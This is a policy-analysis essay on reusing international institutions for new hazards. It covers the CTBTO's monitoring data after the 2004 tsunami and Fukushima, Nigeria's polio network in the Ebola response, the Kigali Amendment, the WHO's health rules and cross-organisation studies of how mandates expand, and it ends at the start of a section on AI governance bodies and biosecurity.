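The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and only 35 had done so by 2025. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the future organisation, has built most of the monitoring system and runs it provisionally. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified by the end of 2025.

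| Type of station | Number planned | Sign of a nuclear test | Other events the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shaking from an underground blast | Earthquakes |
| Underwater sound | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Undersea earthquakes |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Volcanic eruptions |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases | Releases from reactors |

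An underground explosion sends waves through rock much as an earthquake does, so analysts have to find and locate earthquakes to rule them out. Tsunami warning centres also need to know where an earthquake happened, how strong it was and whether it was under the sea. Reactors and bombs both split uranium or plutonium atoms and release many of the same radioactive substances. Using the monitoring data for tsunamis and reactor accidents required no new instruments, only permission to share it.

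### Sharing data after the Indian Ocean tsunami

On 26 December 2004, 78 stations in the nuclear-test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 230,000 people. Their readings went almost immediately to governments that had signed the treaty and subscribed to the data service, including those of Indonesia and Thailand. India received no data because it had not signed. Wider access could have saved few lives that day because the Indian Ocean had no regional warning centre to act on the data.

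Members of the commission had argued for years about releasing data for science and disaster relief. On 4 March 2005, ten weeks after the tsunami, they agreed to share data with UNESCO-recognised warning centres on a trial basis. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* describes the objections members had raised. Some thought the treaty allowed data to go only to governments that had signed it. Others feared that the organisation would turn into a disaster warning service before the test ban was in force. Brazil and Argentina worried that the United States, which had voted against ratification in 1999, would have less reason to ratify if it could get round-the-clock data anyway.

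To meet the second objection, the decision recorded that the new work "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system (CTBTO, 2005). The trial's warning centres reported that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings faster. In November 2006 the commission made the arrangement permanent, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission concludes session* (2006). North Korea had carried out its first nuclear test five weeks earlier, so members were unlikely to forget that the stations were meant to detect such tests.

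By December 2025, 23 warning centres in 22 countries had signed agreements, and 164 stations supplied them with data. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* reports that these data arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources. That is the organisation's own figure, but a few minutes are valuable on a coast that a wave can reach in half an hour. India is still excluded because only treaty signatories can join, a political limit that has lasted longer than any technical one.

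An internal paper in 2005 put the minimum cost of sending raw data at $250,000 a year, excluding extra staff and hardware, or about 0.25% of the organisation's $105 million budget. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it could not have diverted much money from monitoring for nuclear tests. The requirement to send data continuously may have improved that monitoring, since stations that supply a tsunami centre around the clock need prompt repairs.

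The network has money problems, but they have other causes. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the 2025 budget was $139 million, a third more than in 2005, while US prices rose by roughly two-thirds. The comparison is rough because members pay partly in euros and some of the earlier money went on construction. Much of the equipment is past its intended life, and members have frozen the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the European Union was concerned about the freeze and asked countries in arrears to pay.

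The objection from Brazil and Argentina is harder to settle. Of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty needs, 33 had ratified by March 2005, and only 35 had twenty years later. The United States has still not ratified, but the Bush administration opposed the treaty before anyone shared data for tsunami warnings, and there is no sign that withholding the data would have changed its position.

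### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Golan-Vilella's *CTBT Monitors Assist in Fukushima Aftermath* reported that Japan had signed a tsunami data agreement in 2008, and that more than 20 seismic and underwater stations sent readings to the region's warning centres as the earthquake happened. The radionuclide stations were then used for a job the commission had not prepared for in this way.

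The station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, detected radioactive material the next day. CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* traces the plume to eastern Russia by 14 March, the west coast of the United States two days later and the whole northern hemisphere by the fifteenth day. Analysts could tell that it came from a reactor by comparing two forms of caesium, because caesium-134 builds up in reactor fuel over months of use, whereas a bomb makes almost none. They also used weather models to predict which stations the plume would reach next, and the CTBTO said the radioactivity mostly arrived within hours of the predicted time.

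The stations were too slow to help officials decide whether to evacuate a town, though they were fast enough for treaty inspectors, who have days to establish that someone exploded a bomb. Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou (2011) explain in *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that a standard station draws air through a filter for 24 hours, leaves the filter for another 24 so that natural radioactivity can fade, and then measures it for 24 more. Even preliminary results take about 50 hours.

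The instruments were also too sensitive for a station so close to the accident, and xenon levels at Takasaki went far beyond the range the equipment could measure. Power cuts stopped the cooling of the station's detector, so it could not measure the filter from 14 to 15 March, the most radioactive one. The filters catch only particles, and a European network with charcoal traps found that roughly three-quarters of the radioactive iodine in the air was gas. Anyone estimating people's exposure to iodine therefore had to multiply the test-ban readings by about four. The test-ban network was much better at showing where the plume had gone, and that levels far from Japan were too low to harm anyone, than at measuring the danger near the plant.

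Institutional arrangements caused more delay. After Chernobyl, UN bodies and other agencies had formed a committee, coordinated by the IAEA, to share information in radiation emergencies. The test-ban organisation did not belong to it. According to a 2011 UN study in CTBTO's *UN report on international response to the Fukushima nuclear emergency* (2022), close cooperation with the IAEA began only on 21 March, ten days after the earthquake. The organisation joined the committee's video conferences on 11 April and became a member in 2012. The decision that the organisation's own members made in 2005 covered only tsunamis, so officials had to arrange the next use during the accident.

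The accident contaminated Takasaki's equipment, and the station's readings were still raised months later. Using its data for public health did not cause this. The damage to the station's original work did not last. In April 2013 it detected xenon that probably came from North Korea's nuclear test that February.

### Nigeria's polio workers and Ebola

The polio programme might have suffered when its workers left their usual posts to fight Ebola. Nigeria was one of the last countries with wild polio. In October 2012 its government had opened a national emergency centre where officials, the WHO, UNICEF and other partners planned vaccination campaigns together and tracked each team's results. Programme workers across the country also looked for children with sudden limp paralysis, the main sign of polio, and collected samples from them.

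On 20 July 2014, a man infected with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. Doctors at a private hospital suspected Ebola and isolated him, and a laboratory confirmed it on 23 July. That same day, officers from the polio centre went to Lagos to set up an equivalent centre for Ebola, according to *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016). The polio centre's deputy manager took charge of the new centre and brought several technical staff with him.

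Most of the technical staff who traced contacts came from polio surveillance. They adapted a mobile-phone system that had tracked vaccination teams in northern Nigeria, so that tracers could report each visit as they made it. Many already knew how to persuade a frightened family to cooperate. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, give the results up to late September:

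- 894 contacts identified
- about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms
- 20 cases, one of them probable rather than confirmed
- 8 deaths

Contacts received about 21 visits each on average, or one a day for the three weeks that Ebola symptoms can take to appear. The last new patient fell ill at the end of August, and the WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October.

Both accounts come from people who worked on the response or in the organisations behind it, and they credit the emergency centre with much of the success. The centre probably did save time, but Nigeria had other advantages. Health officials knew who the first patient was, a hospital laboratory in Lagos could test for the virus, and the country had been training field epidemiologists for years. Guinea and Liberia had polio surveillance too, but Ebola had spread there for months before the outbreak in Lagos, and the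 West African epidemic infected more than 28,000 people (Umutesi, Moon and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance performance*). Polio workers could trace the 894 contacts in Nigeria but would have struggled to trace a hundred thousand.

The polio network also lacked some things the Ebola response needed. Federal money arrived slowly, and the Lagos state government and foreign partners paid for the early work. The isolation ward opened late because few Nigerian health workers were willing to care for Ebola patients without training. Vaz and colleagues warn that the cost of vehicles, phones and staff could make the response hard to repeat in a poorer place.

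The WHO sent 25 polio staff from other states to the two states with Ebola, where nine of its thirteen polio staff also joined the response. These 34 people were a tiny part of a programme that had paid more than 11,000 staff in Nigeria in 2012. Only about 500 of those were managers, so counting staff understates the loss of the polio centre's deputy head.

Wild polio cases nevertheless continued to fall. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* reports 24 cases in Nigeria between June and September 2013 and one in the same months of 2014. Surveillance still met its national targets, though genetic analysis suggested that it was missing infections in some areas. Polio caused by virus derived from the weakened strains in oral vaccine became more common. Before Ebola arrived, the programme had chosen to concentrate on the wild virus and mostly use a vaccine that did not protect against the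 vaccine-derived strain responsible.

Polio cases might have fallen even faster without the three-month loan of staff to the Ebola response, but the remaining wild polio in 2014 was in Kano and Yobe, in the north, while Ebola was in Lagos and Port Harcourt, in the south. Four more wild cases appeared in Borno in 2016 after nearly two years without any. The Boko Haram insurgency had kept health workers out of much of that state, which explains those cases far better than the loan does. An Ebola epidemic in Lagos would also have stopped vaccination campaigns, so the loan may well have protected polio work.

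Polio staff were already accustomed to other work. A survey in *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* found that those in Nigeria spent about 37 per cent of their time on polio and most of the rest on other vaccines and the health of mothers and children. Polio funders had long been supporting a general health service, whether or not they meant to.

That makes the network vulnerable as polio disappears. An independent commission declared Africa free of wild polio in 2020, and donors have since cut back. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reported that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that pays for much of this work, would cut its budget by 30 per cent in 2026. It was also $1.7 billion short of what it needed up to 2029, mainly because the United States and other rich countries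 had reduced foreign aid. Britain has since announced that it will end its funding. In response, GPEI said the cuts already made had fallen especially on surveillance and outbreak response, the parts Nigeria used against Ebola.

GPEI (2025) planned to concentrate its 2026 spending in Africa on southern and central Africa, the Horn of Africa and the Lake Chad Basin, which includes north-eastern Nigeria. This is sensible for polio, but it leaves other health budgets to pay for surveillance in Lagos, where a traveller with an unfamiliar virus is more likely to land than in the north-east. The initiative cites the wider uses of its network when it asks for money, but donors may accept that argument and still expect someone else to pay.

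### The ozone treaty and climate gases

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Many factories replaced those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Much of that growth was a side effect of the treaty, so the people who ran it had a strong reason to deal with the problem.

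In 2009, the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal, and India and the European Union later made others. The treaty's four earlier amendments had added only chemicals that harmed ozone, and Climate Home News calls the new proposal unprecedented. Some large developing countries argued that HFCs belonged under the UN climate convention. Supporters answered that the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, also obliges its members to guard against changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

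The group of 54 African countries supported the amendment in 2015, according to IGSD (2016). All 197 parties adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. Adoption had taken seven years, even though the treaty was unusually well suited to the job.

The Montreal Protocol suited HFCs mainly because these gases came from industries it already regulated. Refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps account for about nine-tenths of HFC emissions, and the protocol's technical panel already knew the equipment and its makers. The protocol limits how much of a chemical each country makes and uses, which officials can check at a few factories and ports. The climate convention instead counts emissions, which for HFCs means leaks from hundreds of millions of machines.

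The treaty also had a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to convert factories and train technicians. By July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the fund had approved about $172 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries. Developing countries had seen earlier funding promises kept, which made new limits easier to accept.

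Negotiators also gave countries different deadlines. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent, and ten very hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia have until 2047 to cut them by 85 per cent. The amendment took effect in 2019, and 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by mid-2026.

World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat is pleased that use in developing countries began to fall a year earlier, well before they had to make cuts. But part of that fall may come from using up stocks, because most of these countries have limits that depend on how much they used between 2020 and 2022, which gave importers a reason to buy heavily in those years. The Kigali Amendment will be easier to judge after 2029, when most developing countries have to start reducing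 their use.

Taking on HFCs does not seem to have harmed the ozone work. Donors raised the fund's budget from $540 million for 2021 to 2023 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, so the climate task brought in new money. A factory changing its refrigerant can also move straight to one that harms neither ozone nor climate, which saves a second conversion. The most serious lapse of the period was illegal production of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, mainly in eastern China. It began around 2012, while diplomats were negotiating over HFCs. Atmospheric scientists discovered it in 2018, and emissions soon dropped. There is no evidence that the HFC talks kept anyone from catching it sooner.

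### Health rules for any kind of emergency

Parties to the Montreal Protocol spent seven years adding one family of gases. The WHO's members made a much broader change in 2005, when they rewrote the International Health Regulations, the rules for preventing diseases from spreading across borders. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new one, in force since 2007, defines disease as harmful illness "irrespective of origin or source", so it also covers illness caused by chemical spills and radiation. Countries must tell the WHO about serious events and maintain the ability to detect and handle them.

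This greatly expanded the WHO's mandate on paper, but the organization has declared its highest alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern", only for infections. The eight it declared from 2009 to 2024 were for swine flu, polio, Ebola (twice), Zika, COVID-19 and mpox (twice).

The record doesn't prove that the WHO neglects dangers other than infectious disease. It did not declare an emergency over Fukushima, but little radiation reached people outside Japan, and the IAEA's 1986 accident rules already obliged Japan to report the release. Chemical accidents usually harm people near the site, and chemicals do not multiply as they spread. A harder case came in 2022, when medicines contaminated with toxic solvents killed more than 300 people, mostly young children, in the Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. The WHO issued product alerts instead of declaring an emergency. Alerts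 were arguably the right tool, since the remedy was to find and withdraw the contaminated bottles.

Countries' own preparations are better evidence that the broad mandate was not enough. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* explains that each government must report on its capacities every year, scoring itself from 0 to 100. In the 2019 reports from 171 countries, readiness for radiation emergencies averaged 55, among the three lowest of the thirteen capacities and well below disease surveillance. Only 38 per cent of countries scored 80 or more for radiation readiness. Countries that scored low on radiation tended to score low on chemical accidents too.

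A single country's scores can vary widely. For 2024, according to WHO, Timor-Leste gave itself 73 for communicating risks to the public but 20 for both chemical and radiation emergencies. A score of 20 means limited capacity or none. Canada gave itself 100 for both types of emergency. Governments may overstate their own capacity, so the true figures for poorer countries could be lower still.

The main difference from the ozone treaty is that the regulations came without a dedicated fund. Health ministries usually complete the annual reports, and already had epidemiologists and laboratories that test for infections, often paid for by programmes such as polio eradication. Chemical plants and radioactive sources generally come under environment ministries, industrial inspectors or nuclear regulators, none of which answers to the health minister. A poison centre or a laboratory that measures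 radiation in food needs specialists and equipment that disease programmes do not need. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a mechanism to coordinate funding but did not commit donors to any fixed sum.

Some low scores are reasonable. A small country without reactors may do better to rely on the IAEA's assistance convention than to train radiation doctors who might never treat a radiation injury. The same choice would be harder to defend for chemicals, because nearly every country imports pesticides, fuels and industrial solvents, and a poisoning can kill within hours, before foreign help arrives.

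## What studies of many organisations found, 2014–2026

Histories of single institutions can show how officials reuse an institution, but not how common reuse is. Since 2014 political scientists have built datasets covering dozens or hundreds of international organisations, which let them compare those that took on new work with those that didn't.

### Narrow charters and open ones

*Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014) covers 72 organisations between 1950 and 2010 and divides them into two types. Governments set up a task-specific organisation to deal with one defined problem, such as whaling or shipping on the Rhine, and usually admit any country the problem affects. They set up a general-purpose organisation, such as the African Union, because their countries already have something in common, and they let it take up any problems the members come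 to share.

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, extended the data to 76 organisations and classified 44 as task-specific and 32 as general-purpose, based on how precisely their founding documents define their purpose. They also counted how many of 25 policy fields, such as health, energy or trade, each organisation was responsible for each year. Between their founding and 2010, general-purpose organisations added 6.2 fields on average, and task-specific ones added about one. At the average yearly rates, a general-purpose organisation gains a field every five or six years and a task-specific one every 45 years.

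The data include some organisations that closed, such as Comecon, the economic union of the Soviet bloc, so the averages are not based only on survivors. But the 25 fields are too broad to capture most of the reuse described so far. For example, a count of policy fields would have shown little or no change when the IAEA took on reactor accidents and nuclear terrorism. The low figure for task-specific bodies therefore means that they rarely leave their field, though they may still take on new dangers within it. The 76 organisations include the IAEA and the WHO, but neither the OPCW nor the test-ban organisation.

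Hooghe and colleagues' *Online appendix to "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) finds that organisations with open-ended contracts widen their portfolios more, even after allowing for the members' wealth, size and number. However, governments write such contracts mainly when they already trust each other, so a loosely worded charter may not itself make an institution adaptable. The more alike the members are in religion, culture, region, political system and legal tradition, the more likely they are to leave the purpose open. One standard deviation more similarity raises the odds by 336 per cent.

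Hooghe and colleagues do not claim that the contract causes the wider portfolio, because governments foresee the consequences when they choose the wording. Similar countries that expect to cooperate on many things sign an open-ended contract and then do so. Rival powers that copied the wording might get much less from it. The United Nations has an open-ended contract despite its very mixed membership, but it is the most extreme exception in the data. Based on its membership, the statistical model gives it only a 13 per cent chance of having such a contract.

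The appendix also tests whether organisations with one dominant member widen their portfolios more than others. They don't, at least not reliably.

### The first wave of COVID-19

Those figures cover sixty years of mostly gradual change. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, studied how organisations reacted to a single shock. They checked the websites of 75 organisations from the same family of datasets for activity between March and June 2020, and scored each response from 0 to 5.

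| Score | Response | Example | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | International Whaling Commission | 22 (with score 1) | 29% |
| 1 | Statements only | Central African Economic and Monetary Union | | |
| 2 | Limited use of existing tools | World Trade Organization | 35 (with score 3) | 47% |
| 3 | Existing tasks and tools | Southern African Development Community | | |
| 4 | New tasks or new tools | International Monetary Fund | 18 (with score 5) | 24% |
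| 5 | New tasks and new tools | European Union | | |

The middle group mostly gathered data, held online seminars and coordinated between members. In May 2020, for instance, only half of international mail reached its destination because air freight had collapsed. The Universal Postal Union offered analysis and advice, and ran a few small projects. In the top group, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which monitors elections and conflicts, began providing humanitarian aid, and the Council of Europe, best known for its human rights court, began financing health spending.

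The 24 per cent is not the rate at which organisations are reused. An organisation could score 4 by inventing a new tool for its usual work, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did with a new short-term credit line, and that is not reuse. The Universal Postal Union, however, used its existing tools to deliver protective equipment to UN field staff, and this small case of reuse does not move it out of the middle group. The first kind of error overstates reuse and the second understates it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

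Debre and Dijkstra also measured early response, not lasting change. They counted proposals and first steps, and stopped in June 2020 because they regard a crisis as a brief opening in which institutions can move onto a new path. They reasoned that an organisation that did nothing in those months would have little to build on afterwards, which is a reasonable assumption, but they did not test it. The American smallpox campaign of 2003 began with a great deal of new activity but faded within months. Finding out whether any of the 18 organisations changed permanently would require checking their budgets, staff lists and legal mandates several years later. Debre and Dijkstra also did not examine what happened to the organisations' older work.

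Debre and Dijkstra found that staff size was one of the best predictors of how strongly an organisation responded. They estimated that having ten times as many staff multiplied the odds of a stronger response by about 1.6. Many of the 75 organisations have fewer than 50 officials, who may have been fully occupied with keeping meetings going online. General-purpose organisations also responded more strongly than task-specific ones, in line with the longer record. Formal powers mattered less than expected. Organisations that could decide by majority vote responded no more strongly than those that needed consensus, and having both the United States and China as members made no measurable difference. There was weaker evidence that a secretariat's right to propose policies helped.

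Organisations in fields that the pandemic hit hard, such as health, finance or border control, did not score significantly higher than others. If that is right, spare staff matter more than relevant expertise, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on staff size. The estimated effect of working in such a field is positive in all five versions of the statistical model, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With 75 organisations, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The pandemic is also a poor test because it closed borders and offices everywhere, leaving hardly any organisation unaffected.

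The method may exaggerate the effect of staff size, because Debre and Dijkstra could score only what appeared online, and a large secretariat has people to update its website. They acknowledge that this may miss some everyday practice. A small body that lent two experts to a health ministry without announcing it would probably have scored 0 or 1.

### What organisations advertise for

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) uses job advertisements to measure what organisations work on. These are closer to daily work than treaty texts, which show what governments have authorised, or websites, which show what an organisation wants people to know. Liu collected 630,500 advertisements from 234 organisations for the years 2007 to 2024. After labelling about 3,100 by hand, Liu trained a language model to sort the rest into the 25 policy fields that Hooghe and colleagues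 use, plus AI and routine administration. An advertisement that covers farming, trade and development counts as one-third of a job in each. Averaging an organisation's advertisements gives the share of its new work that goes to each field.

Job advertisements have advantages over official reports. They are written for applicants, so managers have little reason to use them to impress governments, and a misleading one attracts the wrong candidates. Contracts in these organisations are often short, so new posts give a reasonable picture of the whole staff fairly quickly.

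The advertisements also show changes that formal measures miss. On paper, the WHO's policy fields have barely changed for decades, but the work it advertises shifts from year to year. About 60 per cent of the work the IAEA advertises is in energy, the category that contains its core nuclear tasks, and the rest is in fields such as health, the environment and agriculture. That mix fits the history of its laboratories.

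Liu attributes these shifts to the influence of principals, the governments an organisation depends on. Senior officials want their organisation to stay relevant and funded, so they watch what its most powerful member cares about and hire accordingly, often before anyone tells them to. Liu interviewed 14 people who had worked with or in 11 organisations. A former senior IMF official said the Fund had moved into climate and health because it needed to be relevant. A senior officer at the International Labour Organization saw climate work, not labour issues, as the future.

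Liu tested the idea with a difference-in-differences design, which compares organisations before and after a sudden change and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. This removes any trend that the two groups share. The leading member of each organisation is the one with the largest economy. For most of the tests, Liu judged whether that country had made an issue a priority by how much more often its speeches at the UN General Assembly mentioned the issue.

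| Event | Organisations affected | Comparison group | Estimated change in share of advertised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 48 whose leading member raised AI as a priority | 24 | AI and telecommunications up 23.7 points |
| Paris climate negotiations, 2015 | 43 whose leading member raised climate as a priority | 4 | Climate up 27.5 points |
| Donald Trump's election, November 2016 | 11 US-led development organisations | 47 | Climate down 26.1 points |
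| Donald Trump's election, November 2016 | All 38 US-led organisations | 47 | Climate down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |

Organisations whose leading member had not taken up the issue showed no significant change after ChatGPT's release or the Paris talks. Liu concludes that organisations widen their scope only when their leading member makes the new issue a priority, and narrow it again when that member loses interest.

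Climate hiring does not seem to have followed earmarked donations. Liu matched the job advertisements of 90 organisations with 342,812 earmarked donations and found that climate donations did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later. This supports the view that officials acted on their own initiative, although they may have been responding to promises or hopes of money in other forms.

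Officials sometimes expand an organisation's work further than the governments overseeing it want. In 2023 the Biden administration told the IMF to concentrate on economic stability, although it favoured international work on climate. In 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, complained that climate, gender and social issues were crowding out the Fund's main task, and called on governments to "make the IMF the IMF again".

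Some evidence supported Bessent. One IMF interviewee told Liu that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" and that the Fund had stopped recruiting traditional macroeconomists. Liu's figures suggest that this is more than one person's grievance. Staff numbers in UN organisations grow by about 3 per cent a year on average. If an organisation of 100 people grows to 103 and puts 5 per cent of its effort into a new issue, the equivalent of about 98 people remain on the old work. If the new issue takes 24 per cent, about 78 remain. Any shift of more than about three percentage points in a year therefore reduces the older work unless the organisation grows unusually fast.

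### How far to trust the job advertisements

Liu's general picture is plausible, but the estimates are weaker than their precision suggests. The AI result depends on very few organisations with different principals. About 45 of the 48 organisations in the group that expanded are European, and most are agencies of the European Union, where Germany has the largest economy. In effect, Liu compares a bloc led by one country with the rest of the world. The EU was also negotiating its AI Act, a law regulating AI systems, during 2023, so many agencies would have had reason to prepare for it whatever Germany's leaders said at the UN. The result holds when Liu excludes the European Commission, but the other EU agencies remain in the sample.

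The result also depends on how Liu classified three countries. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu manually classified them as not having made it a priority. Liu's reason for the United States was that it preferred private initiative and scattered domestic rules to international governance. This is a fair description of American policy, but the classification moves the UN, the WHO, the World Bank and the IAEA into the group that Liu expected not to react, and that group did not react. If Liu had followed the speeches alone, these organisations would have counted against the theory.

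The measure of AI work is also loose. AI posts were so rare, well under 1 per cent of advertised work, that Liu combined them with telecommunications, a category that includes internet policy. Most of the 23.7 points must therefore be other digital work. The group that expanded includes the EU's cybersecurity agency and the agency that runs its large police and border databases, both of which would probably have hired more computer specialists anyway. The group that did not expand includes the International Telecommunication Union, which already worked on telecommunications and had little room to rise. Without a comparison group, the estimated jump is 21 points, but it falls to 11 and is no longer distinguishable from zero when Liu leaves out the first quarter.

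The AI test also begins too late to include some organisations that took up AI early. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released and while the United States was outside the organisation. An existing body can evidently take up AI without American leadership, even if hiring for the work is harder afterwards.

The comparison group in the Paris climate test has only four organisations, including one that helps to identify missing persons and another that promotes democracy. They are a poor guide to how a development bank would have behaved without the Paris talks. The 27.5 points are equivalent to each of the 43 affected organisations hiring an extra 121 people for climate work within about a year, which would be unusually fast.

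The fall after 2016 also looks too large. By Liu's own figures, less than a fifth of the World Bank's advertised work over the whole period concerned the environment, so its share could hardly have fallen by 26 points. Part of the change probably comes from the comparison group moving the other way, and part from statistical noise. Liu also uses economic size to identify the principal, which makes the Asian Development Bank a US-led organisation, although Liu elsewhere uses it as the main example of Japanese influence. If the Asian Development Bank did cut its climate work after 2016, American politics may not be the reason. If it didn't, including it would hide some of the retreat elsewhere.

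These objections mostly concern the size of the changes. The direction is consistent with the interviews, the IMF's repeated quarrels with Washington, and the way FEMA's priorities followed whoever controlled its money. One can reasonably believe that principals steer what organisations work on without believing that a quarter of an organisation's work moves within a year of a speech.

The finding also appears to contradict Hooghe and colleagues, who found that organisations with a dominant member widen their scope no more than others. Both results can hold, because Hooghe and colleagues measured whether an organisation had a dominant member, while Liu measured what that member wanted. A powerful government could push an organisation into one field and out of another, changing the direction of its work without adding to its number of fields. The studies also measure different outcomes, since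 a field can remain in a charter for decades after the last specialist has left.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that international organisations gain powers in sudden leaps during crises. Leaders openly justify these leaps as necessary because of the emergency, and governments then fail to undo them. Most earlier writers described international organisations as widening their role through small steps that governments hardly noticed. If organisations instead shrink back when their principal loses interest, most reuse should be temporary.

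Kreuder-Sonnen's examples come from three very different bodies. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council began to write general laws for all countries and suspended some rights of terrorism suspects. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO warned travellers against visiting affected places, although its members had never authorised it to do so. During the euro crisis that began in 2010, the European Central Bank became a lender of last resort to governments, a role that the EU's treaties appear to forbid. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that at least part of the new authority became permanent in each case. For the WHO, this happened partly through the health rules its members adopted two years after SARS.

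The argument explains three cases, but these are not enough to establish how often emergency powers last. Kreuder-Sonnen describes such leaps as fairly new and limited in number, and measures that quietly lapsed are easy to miss. Debre and Dijkstra's 18 organisations could provide a fairer test, because some of them tried something new under pressure in the same three months, and they were not selected on the basis of whether it lasted.

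Kreuder-Sonnen and Liu also describe different things. A legal power, or a precedent that governments have accepted, costs nothing to keep. Withdrawing it usually takes a new agreement, which any government that likes the power can obstruct. Specialists have to be paid, and an organisation can shed them by not renewing their contracts or by hiring people with other skills instead. An organisation may therefore keep its authority over a danger after losing most of the people who understood that danger. The WHO has been responsible for radiation emergencies since 2007, but many of its members still report little ability to handle one.

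Although their conclusions differ, both accounts find that most euro area governments, including Germany's, privately supported the European Central Bank when it expanded, so the bank was not defying its most powerful members. Neither study tests what happens to an emergency power once its strongest supporter turns against it.

### A finite pool of worry

Principals respond to voters as well as to experts, so it matters how voters divide their concern among risks. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. The risk researcher Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change as the "finite pool of worry". If worry is finite, a new danger lowers concern about old ones even when they are as serious as before. Public support for older programmes would then weaken whenever a new threat reached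 the news.

The early evidence seemed to fit. Weber cited farmers in Argentina whose worry about weather and climate fell as their worry about political instability grew. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, linked a drop in American and European concern about global warming to the recession that began in 2008. But besides occupying people's minds, a recession makes them less willing to pay for climate policy, and some may deal with that by deciding the problem is smaller than they had thought.

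COVID-19 gave researchers a cleaner test, because it was frightening, sudden and unrelated to most people's views on climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate had fallen, and respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the mix of respondents can't have hidden a fall. But the study can't show whether concern would have kept rising without the pandemic, as it might have, since climate protests were spreading in Britain in the spring of 2019.

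Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, distinguished worry about a danger from attention to it. As people posted more about COVID-19 on Twitter, they posted less about climate change. But people who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate, and if anything tended to worry more. This suggests that worry isn't limited in the way attention is.

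Work on one risk can crowd out work on another even when voters fear both, because institutions need attention as well as money. Ministers have a fixed number of hours, and an organisation that grows by 3 per cent a year has a nearly fixed number of posts. In March 2017 a Gallup poll found that 45 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, the highest figure in three decades of polling on the question. Liu estimates that the development organisations led by the United States were cutting back their climate work at the time.

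## AI governance bodies and biological risk, 2023–2026

The AI offices that governments have founded since 2023 began working on a much older danger, the deliberate release of disease, almost as soon as they opened. Reuse usually means giving a new hazard to an existing institution, as governments did with FEMA and the IAEA. Here, new institutions brought money and political attention to a hazard that health agencies and weapons inspectors had worked on for decades. Biosecurity gained if it now has protections it would otherwise have lacked, and the best candidate is a set of American rules on buying made-to-order DNA.

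### Why the institutes started with biology

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials, equipment and a lot of practical knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. That knowledge used to come mainly from experienced colleagues, and an AI model that can answer follow-up questions might replace some of them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that generative AI is now relevant to nearly every step of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to dispersal.

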